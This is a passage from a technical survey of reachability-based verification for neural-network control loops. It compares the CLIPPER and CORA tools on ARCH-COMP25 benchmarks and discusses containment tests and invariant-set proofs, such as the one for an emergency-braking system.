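Every trajectory is therefore back in the initial set at 8 seconds. If the benchmark's "latency" of 0.02 seconds is the control period, 8 seconds is the sampling instant of step 400, and the exact reach set R_400 lies inside R_0. After 8 seconds, the loop can then reach only states that it can already reach in the first 8 seconds. This comparison with the initial set is sound however the tool computed its enclosures.

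The same velocity bound holds at every sampling instant between 8 and 10 seconds, so the state at each of them can serve as a new start. The pole is therefore also settled from 16 to 20 seconds, 24 to 30, 32 to 40, 40 to 50 and so on, which means it stays settled from 32 seconds on.

This works because the controller brings the system back to where it started. The quadrotor instead climbs from a height of around 0 to about 1, so its later reach sets can't fit inside the initial one. A tool would have to compare the later sets with each other or restart the analysis from one of them.

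### Branch and bound in September 2026

CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, splits both neurons and state variables and is among the strongest recent verifiers for discrete-time loops. It checks safety only up to a fixed step and has no containment test. They ran it on 12 instances from the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), using horizons of 10 to 50 steps and replacing the plants with forward Euler models.

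The specification holds in eight of the 12 instances. CLIPPER proved six of these, and CORA proved five under the same conditions. CLIPPER was faster on cruise control, taking half a second to CORA's minute, but slower on the unicycle, taking 79 seconds to CORA's 13. CLIPPER reached no conclusion on the quadrotor or the docking problem. Akinwande and colleagues report a headline figure of 10 out of 12 because they also count four instances with false specifications as solved, since CLIPPER computed enclosures for them.

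On these benchmarks, CLIPPER split only state variables, never neurons. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's controller were unstable in the first pass. Most of the error came from approximating the plant, so a better network verifier alone would probably not bring a reach set inside an earlier one in these runs.

A containment test in CLIPPER would take little computation because the tool's sets are boxes. The test would have to leave out any set that the tool has tightened symbolically, and the boxes may grow too much to pass.

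Work on recurrent networks also uses fixed horizons. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* computes exact sets for a chosen number of steps. In one example, a network with ten hidden neurons imitates a controlled double integrator, and the paper shows enclosures at step 5. A containment test would also have to cover the network's hidden state.

CLIPPER goes beyond a fixed horizon in one case, the camera-based emergency-braking system of Cai and colleagues. Akinwande and colleagues revisit the grid cells that the three-step method left undecided, using two arguments that cover the car's motion until it stops.

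One argument requires no analysis of the network. The controller's braking is never negative and drag slows the car at every step, so a cell is safe if the obstacle is farther away than the car could coast with only drag slowing it. The other is to enclose the states one step at a time until the speed reaches zero, and check that the car never reaches the obstacle. A stopped car stays where it is, so the stopped states in front of the obstacle form an invariant set, and the proof holds for all time without comparing enclosures.
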